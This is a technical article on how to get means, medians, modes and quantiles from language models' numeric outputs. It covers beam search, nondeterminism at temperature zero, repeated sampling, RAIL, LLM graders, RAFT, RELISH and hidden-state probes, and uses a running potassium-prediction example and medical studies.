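Beam search is a less short-sighted way to look for the most probable sequence. As Aboulalaâ describes it, beam search keeps a fixed number of partial sequences, called the beam width, extends each by one token in every possible way, and keeps the most probable results. With a width of 2, it would keep both 5 and 3 as first digits for potassium, and 3.9 would be the most probable candidate at the last step. A width of 2 misses the mode when the mode's first digit is only the third most probable. This would happen if 4.0 had a probability of 0.26 and the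 values beginning with 3 and those beginning with 5 each had a total probability of 0.37, with no single value above 0.26.

The more common version of beam search adjusts each score for length, so that longer texts are not at a disadvantage. This is a bad idea for numbers, because it can rank a less probable number above a more probable one. If 5.2 has a probability of 0.10 and 5.25 has 0.06, dividing the logarithm of each probability by the number of tokens ranks 5.25 first.

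A search can also guarantee that it has found the most probable string. It extends the most probable unfinished string at each stage, and stops when a finished number is more probable than every unfinished string. For potassium, it would complete the values beginning with 5, then those beginning with 3, and stop at 3.9, which has a probability of 0.25. The only unfinished string left would be 4, and no value beginning with 4 can be more probable than their total of 0.15.

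For short numbers, a user can score every candidate. There are 90 potassium values from 1.0 to 9.9, for example. One pass of the model over a known text gives the next-token probabilities at every position, so if the number always stops after one decimal place, nine passes are enough, one for each first digit followed by a decimal point. The user can then add up the probabilities of the different ways of writing the same value. This requires access to the model's probabilities. Jin, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Demystifying Large Language Models for Medicine* that a model on the user's own machines can provide them but a commercial interface often does not.

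Aboulalaâ reports that conversational systems no longer use beam search, because in long-form writing the most probable text is often short, repetitive or bland. That objection doesn't apply to a potassium level, where style doesn't matter. A better objection is that searching for the most probable number finds the mode, which may be the wrong value to report. A user who has the full list of probabilities can just as easily calculate the median, the mean or a quantile.

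### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before the answer. The probability of a final number $y$ is then a sum over every line of reasoning $r$ that the model could have written:

$$P(y) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(y \mid r)$$

Greedy decoding follows one line of reasoning and takes the most probable number after it. Suppose the reasoning for the potassium patient ends with the conclusion that the level will stay at about 5.2. The model may then give 5.2 a probability of 0.98, because any other number would contradict what it has just written. But 5.2 may have a probability of only 0.10 across all the lines of reasoning the model could have followed. The 0.98 measures how well the number fits the reasoning and is weak evidence that the patient's potassium will be 5.2.

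The size of this effect depends on how much the reasoning settles. Statisticians split the variance of a prediction into the average variance within each line of reasoning and the variance between the lines:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = E[\text{Var}(Y \mid R)] + \text{Var}(E[Y \mid R])$$

Suppose the reasoning decides only whether the potassium will come down or stay high, and leaves the exact value open. In the potassium table, the variance within these two groups averages 0.014, out of a total of 0.4525, so a user who looked at the probabilities at the end of one greedy answer would see only 3 per cent of the variance.

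When a model reasons before giving a number, greedy decoding may not lead to the conclusion the model would reach most often. A model can word an argument in many ways, and the most probable opening sentence may belong to an argument whose conclusion is rare overall. To find out how often the model reaches each conclusion, a user has to sample new reasoning several times and compare the final numbers.

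### What developers advise and allow

According to Aboulalaâ, DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for its open model, which rules out greedy decoding. The range is meant to avoid endless repetition at lower temperatures and incoherence at higher ones.

Other developers have removed the choice from some or all of their newer models. *Create chat completion*, a page in OpenAI's programming reference, states that support for settings can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. LiteLLM, which makes software that connects programs to many companies' models, reports that GPT-6 Astra accepts no temperature setting while reasoning is on. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports requesting a temperature of 0.1 from GPT-5 nano and getting an error message that the model supports only the default of 1.

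Anthropic let users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 set either temperature or top-p, but not both. For later versions, the *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* and *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, state that Claude no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k and that setting them has no effect. Google's interface also ignores these settings for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

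Ignoring the temperature setting is riskier than returning an error, because software written for an older model may keep setting the temperature to zero and receive sampled answers without warning. Each potassium prediction would then be a single random draw, with up to twice the squared error of the mean.

### Why the same request can give different answers

The main practical advantage of greedy decoding, where it is available, is repeatability. It involves no random draw, so the same patient record should always produce the same number. In practice, the number often varies between runs because of how computers add.

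Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,000 + 8 to 1,010. A language model does a huge number of these additions for every token.

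Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the varying answers mainly to changes in batch size. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the software divides up long sums differently for different batch sizes. The scores for a patient's record can therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the model at that moment. The calculations that produce these scores normally give identical results whenever the server processes an identical set of requests, so the main cause is not, as is often claimed, that graphics processors do many additions at once and finish them in an unpredictable order.

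Fixing the random seed, the number that starts a computer's sequence of random draws, doesn't solve this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the randomness of sampling, while batch effects change the scores. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) adds that the effect may also matter at temperatures above zero, because the token probabilities shift.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the researchers replaced the software with a version that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

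### Near-ties and the first digit

A batch effect can change a token only if two candidates are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close the tie has to be. They ran a small Qwen model on texts one at a time and then in batches of 32, and compared the most probable token at 32,640 positions. In float16, a 16-bit number format, 62 of the choices changed. In every case the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart, so the first token was at most about 5 per cent more probable than the second.

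In a further comparison, more choices changed at lower precision. None changed in the 32-bit format float32, 45 changed in float16, and 320 (about 1 per cent of positions) changed in bfloat16, which rounds eight times as coarsely as float16. In bfloat16 tests on school mathematics problems, the median gap between the scores at the tokens that changed was 0.125.

The first digit of the potassium result is a near-tie of this kind. The digits 5 and 3 have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40, so their scores differ by $\ln(0.45/0.40)$, or about 0.118. If a different batch size reduced that gap by 0.125, 3 would become the most probable digit and greedy decoding would report 3.9 instead of 5.2. The distribution's mean would fall only from 4.50 to 4.46.

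When greedy decoding is not perfectly repeatable, it can be the least stable choice, because a tiny change in probability can make its output jump from one group of values to the other. The same change barely affects a mean calculated from the model's probabilities. An average of a few random draws is less stable than that mean, because the draws vary from run to run.

Short answers have fewer tokens that can change. If changing the batch changed 1 per cent of tokens, a three-token number would change about 3 per cent of the time, and a 77-token answer more than half the time. These figures are rough because some digits will be much closer to a tie than an average token. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8 per cent of the model's answers to the mathematics problems differed somewhere between single and batched runs. They reduced this to 38.1 per cent by training the model to widen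 the gap between its two highest scores, but accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

A number that follows long reasoning can change if any of the text before it changes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, small rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and affect the accuracy of the answers.

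### How much answers vary in practice

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. Accuracy varied between runs by up to 15 per cent on some tasks. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs to only half of the college mathematics questions. It answered 88 per cent of them correctly at least once, but only 44 per cent correctly every time. On a logic task, it gave the same answer in every run to 99.6 per cent of the questions, although the full text of its response was identical for only 36.8 per cent.

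Longer answers varied more in that study, as we would expect from near-ties. The researchers could only guess at the causes inside the commercial services, but Llama-3-8B repeated its answers exactly when they ran it on their own processors without the usual techniques for speeding up a server.

More recent measurements are less alarming. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that repeated outputs at temperature zero differed in wording 1 to 7 per cent of the time, depending on the task. Fewer than 1 per cent differed when another language model judged whether the answers were equivalent.

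An average can stay steady while individual results change. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports three runs of GPT-5, which doesn't let users set the temperature. The success rate was close to 96 per cent in each run, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 items. A hospital that checked only the average error of its potassium predictions could miss a patient whose prediction moved from 3.9 to 5.2 between runs.

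### Making the answers repeatable

Anyone who controls the server can remove the batch effect. Thinking Machines Lab's version of the software took 42 seconds to answer 1,000 requests to a smaller Qwen model, compared with 26 seconds for the standard version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same approach into SGLang, a widely available program for running language models. *LLM-42* (2026) presents an alternative that generates text at full speed and checks the tokens against a repeatable calculation. Running the model in float32 also worked in Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, but required about twice as much memory and computation.

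A hospital that tests for repeatability should vary both the length of the records and the number of simultaneous requests. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batch size did not affect one model's scores on 512-token texts. On 384-token texts, however, batches of 8 or 16 changed the gap between the leading scores at more than half of the positions, so a test that used only the longer texts would have missed the effect.

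A server that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can give a different one after a hardware upgrade. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or version of the graphics processors can significantly alter a model's responses.

A company can also replace or withdraw the model itself. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted to repeat part of *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* at a different temperature, but the two Claude versions they had used were no longer available. They had also reached one Mistral model through an address that doesn't specify a version, so the company could change the model while their requests stayed the same. To reproduce an old prediction, a hospital needs to record the exact model version and keep access to it, which is easier if the model runs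 on the hospital's own machines.

### Medical studies at temperature zero

Medical researchers often recommend a temperature of zero, sometimes for repeatability and sometimes for accuracy. Jin and colleagues advise starting there "to get deterministic results for reproducibility" and raising the temperature only when varied answers are useful, for example to combine several of them. This is a sensible starting point, but a temperature of zero does not guarantee deterministic results from a commercial service.

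Jarrett, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy*, concluded that a low temperature gave the most accurate diagnoses. They gave GPT-4o four emergency cases, each 250 times at five temperatures, and asked for a leading diagnosis and two alternatives. When the cases included physical examination findings, the leading diagnosis was right every time at temperature zero and 89.4 per cent of the time at temperature 1.

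The results were quite different without the examination findings. At temperature zero, GPT-4o got two of the cases right all 250 times and the other two wrong all 250 times, for an average accuracy of 50 per cent. The average at temperature 1 was almost the same, at 48 per cent. For myxoedema coma, a dangerous complication of an underactive thyroid, the leading diagnosis was never right at temperature zero and was right 9.2 per cent of the time at temperature 1. But the three suggestions included the correct diagnosis every time at temperature zero, compared with 82.8 per cent of the time at temperature 1.

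Both sets of results fit the explanation that a low temperature makes the model's most likely answer more frequent, which helps when that answer is right and hurts when it is wrong. The lower accuracy at temperature 1 is the accuracy of a single random draw. A majority vote over the 250 answers would have given the right diagnosis even in the worst case with examination findings, an infection of the bile ducts, where 70.4 per cent of the draws were correct. GPT-4o wasn't fully repeatable at temperature zero either. Across the 250 runs of each case, it gave between three and six different diagnoses, whereas identical lists would have contained only three.

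He, Mung and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal LLM-driven IoT digital healthcare platform for intelligent dysphagia dietary monitoring*, call a low temperature "a safety-critical requirement". Their system uses a photograph of a meal for someone who has difficulty swallowing to rate the food's texture from 0 to 7. They report more missed hazards at higher temperatures, but their other measures show no steady trend. The Qwen model's results on 115 images were as follows.

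| Temperature | Exact level | Mean absolute error (levels) | Rated at least two levels too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 61.7% | 0.85 | 10.4% |
| 0.3 | 57.4% | 0.90 | 11.3% |
| 0.7 | 60.9% | 0.83 | 8.7% |
| 1.0 | 58.3% | 0.98 | 13.9% |

The lowest temperature, 0.01, had the most exact matches, but 0.7 had the smallest average error and the fewest ratings that were at least two levels too low. These differences amount to a few images. At 0.01, the same model rated 10.4 per cent of the images at least two levels too low in the temperature comparison and 12.2 per cent in the paper's main comparison. That difference is as large as the one between the results at 0.01 and 0.7, so the evidence is too weak to show that a low temperature made the ratings safer.

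The same paper includes a small comparison between a commercial service and a local model. In five repeated trials on one meal, the length of Qwen's answers at the rating step had a standard deviation of 41 tokens, while a Gemma model on the researchers' own machines wrote 1,011 tokens every time.

Repeatability alone says nothing about accuracy. A program that reported a potassium of 4.0 for every patient would be perfectly repeatable.

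McCalla and colleagues found a consistent and harmful error. They gave ten models short descriptions of patients with possible eating disorders, varying details such as race and gender but keeping the clinical text identical. In the ambiguous cases, the models diagnosed major depression in 62 per cent of the descriptions of Black patients and 24.8 per cent of those of White patients. The researchers used a temperature of 0.1 because some companies don't guarantee identical answers at zero. When they later ran eight of the models on a subset of the cases at both temperatures, 97.5 per cent of the diagnoses agreed, so lowering the temperature to zero would have done little to remove the disparity.

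## Estimating the mean, median and spread from a model's output

Greedy decoding returns one number and discards the rest of the predictive distribution. Anyone who wants the mean, the median or a range has to recover that distribution first, and the methods available depend on how much access they have to the model. If they see only the text of its answers, they can ask the same question many times and summarise the results. If they also see the token probabilities, they can often calculate the summary directly. If they have the model's weights, they can train it for the task, or estimate the number from its internal state before it writes a digit.

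### Repeated draws

To estimate the mean, send the same request $K$ times at a temperature of 1, extract a number $y_i$ from each answer, and average them. The draws also give an estimate of the standard deviation, $s$, and of the standard error, which measures how far the average typically lies from the mean of the model's distribution:

$$\bar{y} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} y_i \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(y_i - \bar{y})^2 \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{K}}$$

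The potassium distribution has a standard deviation of 0.67 mmol/L, so the average of 16 draws has a standard error of 0.17. About 95 per cent of runs would give an average between 4.2 and 4.8, and a clinician who asked twice about the same patient could see noticeably different numbers. Cutting the standard error to 0.05 would take about 180 draws.

Estimating the median can take more draws than estimating the mean. The potassium median is 4.0, but 45 per cent of the probability lies in the upper group of values. With 15 draws, most of them fall in the upper group about 35 per cent of the time, which makes the sample median 5.0 or higher. Even with 101 draws, this happens about 16 per cent of the time.

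The tails are also hard to estimate. For a continuous quantity, there is a 44 per cent chance that all 16 draws fall below the model's 95th percentile, so the largest draw is a poor guide to how high the value might go.

The standard error covers only the noise from drawing. Finding out whether the model's distribution is right takes a comparison with real results.

### The RAIL procedure

Lukasik and colleagues turned this into a general procedure with the name RAIL, for "regression-aware inference with LLMs". It has four steps:

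1. Draw $K$ answers at a sampling temperature $T$, and record each number $\hat{y}_i$ with the probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the model assigned to it.
2. Choose an effective temperature $T'$ and compute $\alpha = T/T' - 1$.
3. Give each draw the weight $\hat{p}_i^{\,\alpha}$.
4. Return the weighted mean if the loss is squared error, or the weighted median if it is absolute error.

The weights simulate sampling at a lower temperature, using draws already made. If $T'$ equals $T$, then $\alpha$ is zero, every draw counts equally, and the user doesn't need the probabilities.

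The weighting can change the estimated mean substantially. With $T = 1$ and $T' = 1/4$, each draw's weight is the cube of its probability. For the potassium distribution, that moves the mean from 4.5 to about 4.0, because 3.9 is the most probable single value. Sampling each digit at a temperature of 1/4 would instead move the mean up to about 4.7, because 5 is the most probable first digit. The results differ because the weighting sharpens the distribution over whole numbers, while low-temperature sampling sharpens the distribution for each token. Neither method gives the mean of the model's own distribution, so a temperature other than 1 is worth using only if it reduces the error on cases with known results.

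In their main 2024 test, Lukasik and colleagues used Google's PaLM-2 models and 1,500 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. They drew 16 answers for each pair. The table gives the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error.

| PaLM-2 model | Greedy | RAIL, effective temperature 1/4 | Plain mean of draws at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1.078 | 1.028 | 1.007 |
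| Small | 0.685 | 0.649 | 0.641 |
| Large | 0.628 | 0.610 | 0.580 |

In the paper's main comparison, RAIL reduced the error by 5 per cent for the small model and 3 per cent for the large one. The plain mean reduced it by 6 and 8 per cent, and these figures were the same when the researchers chose the temperature on part of the data and tested on the rest. RAIL's smaller gain for the large model on this task therefore seems to come from the weighting.

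When the models predicted star ratings from Amazon reviews, however, the weighted median reduced the small model's mean absolute error from 0.301 to 0.285 stars, but the large model's only from 0.294 to 0.291. The large model's 16 draws varied little on this task, so a summary of them couldn't differ much from the greedy answer. Their entropy, a measure of how widely answers spread over different values, was 0.36, compared with 0.98 on sentence similarity.

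Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first few draws. In a test at temperature 0.25, the average of two draws already had a slightly lower error than greedy decoding on sentence similarity, and eight draws gave at least three quarters of the improvement from sixteen.

Extra draws can add little computation. A server can process a long patient record once and reuse that work for every draw, and the number itself takes only a few tokens. The saving is much smaller for a model that reasons before it answers, because every draw needs its own reasoning.

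### Outliers and unusable answers

A single wildly wrong draw can badly distort an average. Suppose, as before, that the potassium model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of writing 520. The chance of getting at least one 520 in 16 draws is 1.6 per cent, and one such draw raises the average to about 37.

The measured error of the mean can grow as more draws are taken. Song and Bahri found this in some of their tests of models that write the power of ten before the digits, where one wrong token can multiply a number a thousandfold. In theory, the expected squared error still falls with every added draw, as the formula for the standard error implies. But a very rare outlier may not turn up in a test with few draws. Taking more draws makes it more likely to turn up, and the measured error jumps when it does.

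The simplest remedy for outliers is to fix a plausible range before looking at any predictions and discard draws outside it. A laboratory, for example, already knows the range of potassium values its analyser can report. Another option is to use the median, since a single value of 520 among 16 draws barely moves it. Lower temperatures and truncation also remove outliers, but they narrow the distribution. Song and Bahri used a method from coding theory. They trained the model to write each number several times, then took a majority vote at each digit position. This greatly reduced the error from outliers, although too many repetitions made the task harder to learn.

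Some answers contain no usable number. The model may refuse, give a range such as "3.9 to 4.2", or use the wrong unit. Lukasik and colleagues mention replacing a non-numeric answer with a default such as 0.0, though they found that good models rarely needed this. For potassium it would be a mistake, because a single zero among 16 draws lowers an average of 4.5 by nearly 0.3. It is better to draw again and record how often an answer is unusable. A high failure rate for one patient may mean that the model can't interpret the record reliably.

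A user who controls the model can instead block every token that could not continue a valid number. Blocking and drawing again give different distributions. Suppose a model starts half its answers with 3 and half with 5, and half of those that start with 5 turn into unusable text. A third of the valid answers start with 5 if the user draws again, compared with half if the user blocks the unusable continuations. The choice matters only if failures are common and more frequent for some values than others.

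### Voting for the most common answer

Self-consistency, the majority vote over worked solutions mentioned earlier, comes from Xuezhi Wang and other researchers. It estimates the mode from the same draws by counting how many solutions lead to each number.

Voting works well when one answer is much more probable than the others. In the earlier multiplication example, the model gave the right product a probability of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.3, so the right answer would win a majority of fifteen draws 95 per cent of the time. Voting works much less well for the potassium distribution, where the mode, 3.9, has a probability of 0.25 and its neighbour, 4.0, has 0.15. There, 3.9 would need roughly 100 draws to beat 4.0 in 95 per cent of runs. If the model wrote three decimal places, few draws would match and the vote would be nearly meaningless. Rounding the draws first creates larger groups, but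 the winner then depends on the rounding.

The program that counts the votes should compare values rather than strings, so that "4" and "4.0" count together.

Lukasik and colleagues tested keeping only the draw to which the model assigned the highest probability, and it did badly. On sentence similarity, the large model's error was 0.989 with this rule and 0.628 with greedy decoding.

### Calculating from token probabilities

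If the answer is a single token, such as a rating from 1 to 5 or a bin for a laboratory result, one pass through the model gives the whole distribution. The user keeps the probabilities of the allowed answers, rescales them to add up to 1, and computes the mean, the median or any quantile. This takes no more computation than greedy decoding and has no sampling noise. With bins, the user also has to choose a value to represent each bin before calculating a mean.

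For numbers of several tokens, the user can score a list of candidates and weight each value $v$ in the list by the probability of its string:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\sum_{v} v\,P(v)}{\sum_{v} P(v)}$$

The denominator shows how much of the model's probability the list covers, so it is a useful check. For potassium, a list in steps of 0.5 would contain 4.0, 5.0 and 5.5, which together have only 27 per cent of the probability. Their mean is 4.54, which happens to be close to the right answer, but it is unreliable because the list leaves out most of the probability.

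Lukasik and colleagues give an extreme example of the error a coarse list can cause. Suppose a model predicts a similarity between 0 and 5, puts nearly all its probability close to 0.7, and spreads the rest evenly over the other values. A list in steps of 0.5 misses the peak, so the mean computed from it is 2.5, even though nearly every random draw would be close to 0.7.

They also compared averaging over a coarse list of 11 evenly spaced values with averaging over random draws, using three sizes of the open model FLAN-T5. Random draws gave the lower error at every size. For the largest model, the error was 0.676 with draws, 0.713 with greedy decoding, which does no averaging, and 0.741 with the list.

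### Evidence from language models as graders

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, and most direct comparisons of the mean with the mode come from this work. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asked four models which of two responses was better and checked their choices against human preferences. In the simplest version, the model scored each response from 1 to 9 and the higher score won. The researchers used either the most probable score (the mode) or the mean of the score distribution, and compared the two across different models, question formats and sets of questions. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

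Much of this advantage came from breaking ties. When GPT-4o scored responses without writing any reasoning, the mode (the most probable score) was the same for both responses in 17 per cent of pairs on the larger test, and a tie earned half a point. Accuracy was 84.0 per cent with the mode and 88.0 per cent with the mean, but only 85.2 per cent when the researchers rounded the mean to a whole score. The mode still tied in 20 per cent of pairs when GPT-4o used a finer scale, from 1 to 99.

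The same advantage would help a hospital that wanted to rank patients by expected potassium. It matters less for predicting one patient's value, where a tie between two patients does no harm. The models are also old. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Asking GPT-4o to write a brief explanation before scoring reduced the standard deviation of its scores from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on the nine-point scale, because the score followed from the one view given in the explanation. Scores without an explanation were more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons that used the mean. For Llama-3.1-8B, dropping the explanation raised the accuracy of the mean from 72.7 to 79.3 per cent, but that of the mode only from 69.6 to 72.2.

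Reasoning did help smaller models when they had to name the better response directly instead of scoring each one. In one such test, removing the reasoning cut accuracy from 75.4 to 33.4 per cent. So skipping the reasoning is advisable only when the model can make the judgement without it. A prediction that depends on a calculation or a long record may well need reasoning.

Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding for the explanations, so each score distribution came from a single line of reasoning. A user who wants both the reasoning and the full spread can sample the reasoning several times, read the probabilities of the final number each time, and average the distributions. The less the reasoning determines the final number, the more this improves on averaging the sampled numbers. In the earlier potassium example, the reasoning accounted for 97 per cent of the variance, so reading the probabilities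 would reduce the variance of the average by only 3 per cent, and a user with access only to the text could do almost as well.

### Soft scores, hard scores and several models at once

In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, which graded summaries, conversations, translations and other texts. A hard score was the most probable label, and a soft score was the mean over all the labels. Soft scores agreed better with human rankings than hard scores did in most of the usable runs.

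The researchers also tested how much of the distribution a user needs. They trained a small program to combine the six models' outputs and varied its inputs. Its average rank correlation with human scores was 0.26 with only hard scores, 0.31 with only soft scores, and 0.37 with both. Adding other summaries of the distributions, such as their entropy, raised it to just 0.38, an improvement that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that the mean and the mode together contain most of the useful information in a grader's distribution. Two graders can still have the same mean of 2 when one is certain of that score and the other is split between 1 and 3.

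The scale mattered too. Liu and colleagues tried five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, on 30 combinations of model and dataset, and each scale was best for at least one combination. A developer should therefore test the scale or the number of bins along with the method of averaging.

Averaging across models can remove errors that averaging one model's draws cannot, but only if the models make different mistakes. If $m$ models have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between each pair, their average has an error variance of

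$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

Liu and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.78 between their six models' errors. With that correlation, averaging all six reduces the error variance by less than a fifth, and adding more similar models could not bring the reduction above 22 per cent. Using a better single model may help more than averaging. In four tests, each pairing a dataset with a scoring scale, the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 had an average correlation of 0.57 with human scores, compared with 0.50 for the trained combination of six small models.

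### Training a model to write numbers

A developer who has the model's weights and enough past cases can train it to predict the quantity directly. The method closest to ordinary language modelling is decoding-based regression, in which a model learns to write the digits of the correct answer. Song and Bahri attached a single-layer digit-writing network to another network that processed the input. The digit-writing network made up less than a tenth of the whole.

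Trained with the usual next-token objective on public prediction tasks with up to 10,000 examples each, the model ranked the cases better than a conventional numeric output on most tasks. For nearly all the tasks, training and tuning took at most 20 minutes on one older graphics processor, so a hospital could try this on its own data.

The trained model still gives a full distribution. Song and Bahri compared how well it and a common alternative, a mixture of bell curves, fitted the data. The mixture fitted some datasets best but failed badly on others, while the model that generates digits was reliable on all of them. Plain sampling at a temperature of about 1 matched the true distributions best. The user can summarise the draws in any of the ways above.

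Because the next-token objective ignores numerical distance, RAFT, a 2025 method from Lukasik and other researchers, trains the model on the error of its mean instead. At each training step, it computes the mean of the model's distribution, usually over a list of candidate values, and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared distance from the true result $y^*$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RAFT}} = \left(y^* - \sum_v v\,P(v)\right)^2$$

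This objective depends only on the mean. If the true potassium is 4.5, a model that puts all its probability on 4.5 has zero loss, and so does a model with the two-peaked distribution from the table. Training doesn't push the spread towards the right width, so an interval read from a RAFT model's probabilities needs to be checked before it is used.

TRACT, also from 2025, extends the idea to models that explain their answers. Su and Lease describe TRACT as training a grader to write its reasoning along with a score, using an objective that accounts for the score's numerical error.

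### Replacing the written number

RELISH, the method that Su and Lease propose, predicts a number without writing it out as text. The language model processes the input with its weights fixed. A small added network starts with a learned list of numbers as its running summary. It compares this summary with the model's internal representation of every token, updates it with the relevant information, and repeats this twice more. A linear formula then turns the final summary into the prediction. The added network has about 3.5 million trainable parameters, compared with 8 to 32 billion parameters in the language models Su and Lease used.

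They compared the main methods on six datasets of sentence similarity, translation quality and code quality, with four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In the table below, the correlation is with human ratings, and the error is the root-mean-square error as a percentage of the range of possible ratings. LoRA is a common way to train a model with less compute by adding a small set of new weights.

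| Method | Training | Correlation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One written answer | None | 0.55 | 25.1% |
| RAIL (average of draws) | None | 0.56 | 25.5% |
| One written answer, 128 examples in the prompt | None | 0.52 | 22.2% |
| One written answer | LoRA | 0.57 | 18.9% |
| RAIL | LoRA | 0.62 | 17.9% |
| Simple two-layer network | Added network only | 0.56 | 17.8% |
| RAFT | LoRA | 0.66 | 15.7% |
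| RELISH | Added network only | 0.73 | 12.6% |

Averaging draws from the untrained models gave a slightly higher error than a single written answer. This may be because averaging removes only the noise from sampling. If a model rates every translation 20 points too high, the average of its draws will also be about 20 points too high. The results fit this explanation, because averaging put the cases in a slightly better order, and it reduced the error once the models had learned the scale in training. A hospital with even a modest number of past results would probably gain more from using them to correct such a bias than from taking more draws.

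RAFT did best with fewer than 256 training examples and RELISH with more than 512. RELISH is much faster to run than RAFT, which has to score a list of candidates for each prediction.

RELISH returns a single number with no spread. Su and Lease suggest replacing its final formula with quantile heads, which are separate outputs for chosen quantiles, but leave this for future work. Each output would learn from the pinball loss. For a quantile level $\tau$, a predicted quantile $q$ and a true result $y$, the loss is

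$$\max\big(\tau(y - q),\ (1-\tau)(q - y)\big)$$

With $\tau = 0.8$, this loss is 0.8 per unit when the prediction is too low and 0.2 per unit when it is too high, the same four-to-one ratio as in the earlier potassium example. Minimizing it therefore trains the output to predict the 0.8-quantile. A developer who knows the relative clinical harm of the two errors in advance can train for that one quantile alone. With several outputs, the predicted quantiles can come out in the wrong order, with the 0.9-quantile below the 0.8-quantile, but sorting them fixes this.

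### Reading the distribution from hidden states

A developer who has the weights but no past results can still avoid repeated sampling by using a probe, a small network that learns to predict something from a language model's hidden states. A hidden state is the long list of numbers the model computes for each token at each layer as it processes text. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, trained probes to predict the mean, median and quantiles of the numbers a model would write, before it wrote any of them.

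Their main experiments used Llama-2-7B, an old, small model, because it gives each digit its own token. This makes the test harder, as the model must write several digits before the number's size is fixed. The researchers gave it sequences of numbers, such as points along a noisy wave, and asked for the next one. They drew 100 answers for each sequence to estimate the distribution. They then trained the probe to predict summary statistics of those answers from the last token's hidden states in the model's final eight layers. One part of the probe predicted the order of magnitude and was right more than 90 per cent of the time. Another part predicted the value within that order of magnitude.

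Piskorz and colleagues also compared the predictions with the true next value. The table gives the mean squared error for sequences between −1 and 1.

| Summary | From the model's answers | From the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 0.0668 | 0.0652 |
| Mean | 0.0555 | 0.0562 |
| Median | 0.0553 | 0.0561 |

The mean of the model's answers had a 17 per cent lower error than its greedy answer, as expected from the theory of squared error. The probe for the mean was nearly as accurate after a single pass through the model, and it beat the average of sampled answers until that average included 20 to 25 samples. Greedy answers were the hardest of the three for a probe to reproduce. The researchers suggest this is because the greedy answer results from choosing one token at a time and is not a simple property of the distribution.

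Probes for quantiles were also accurate, with 90 per cent intervals that contained about 91 per cent of the model's own answers. These figures show only that the probes had learned the model's distribution. If the model is overconfident about potassium, an accurate probe will reproduce that overconfidence.

The probes transferred poorly to new kinds of data. When the researchers trained and tested them on the same collection of real series, such as births and airline passengers, the 90 per cent intervals contained 88.5 per cent of the model's answers. The figure fell to 82.1 per cent for types of series missing from the training data, and to 67.7 per cent for probes trained only on artificial sequences. A hospital would therefore need to train the probe on its own records, and retrain it whenever it changed the model.

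Building the training data is also slow, since each example takes 100 draws. Generating one of the artificial datasets took up to 10 hours, and training a probe took up to four more. Training a probe makes sense for a prediction that a hospital repeats thousands of times a day, but not for occasional questions. If the hospital has the true results for its past patients, it can train the probe on those instead of the model's draws and avoid copying the model's mistakes.

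### Choosing a method by access

The table lists the most practical choices for each level of access. Every method available with less access also works with more.

| Access | Method | What it gives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Average or median of repeated draws | Any summary, including the spread | Sampling noise, outliers and unusable answers |
| Text only, one exact answer expected | Majority vote | The mode | Fails when few draws agree |
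| Token probabilities, short answers | Calculation over all labels, bins or candidate values | Any summary, without sampling noise | A coarse list misses peaks, and written reasoning narrows the distribution |
| Weights, no past results | Probe on hidden states | The model's own mean, median and quantiles | Copies the model's errors and transfers poorly |
| Weights, up to about 250 past results | RAFT | The mean | Spread has no reason to be right |
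| Weights, more than about 500 past results | RELISH | One number | Gives no spread |
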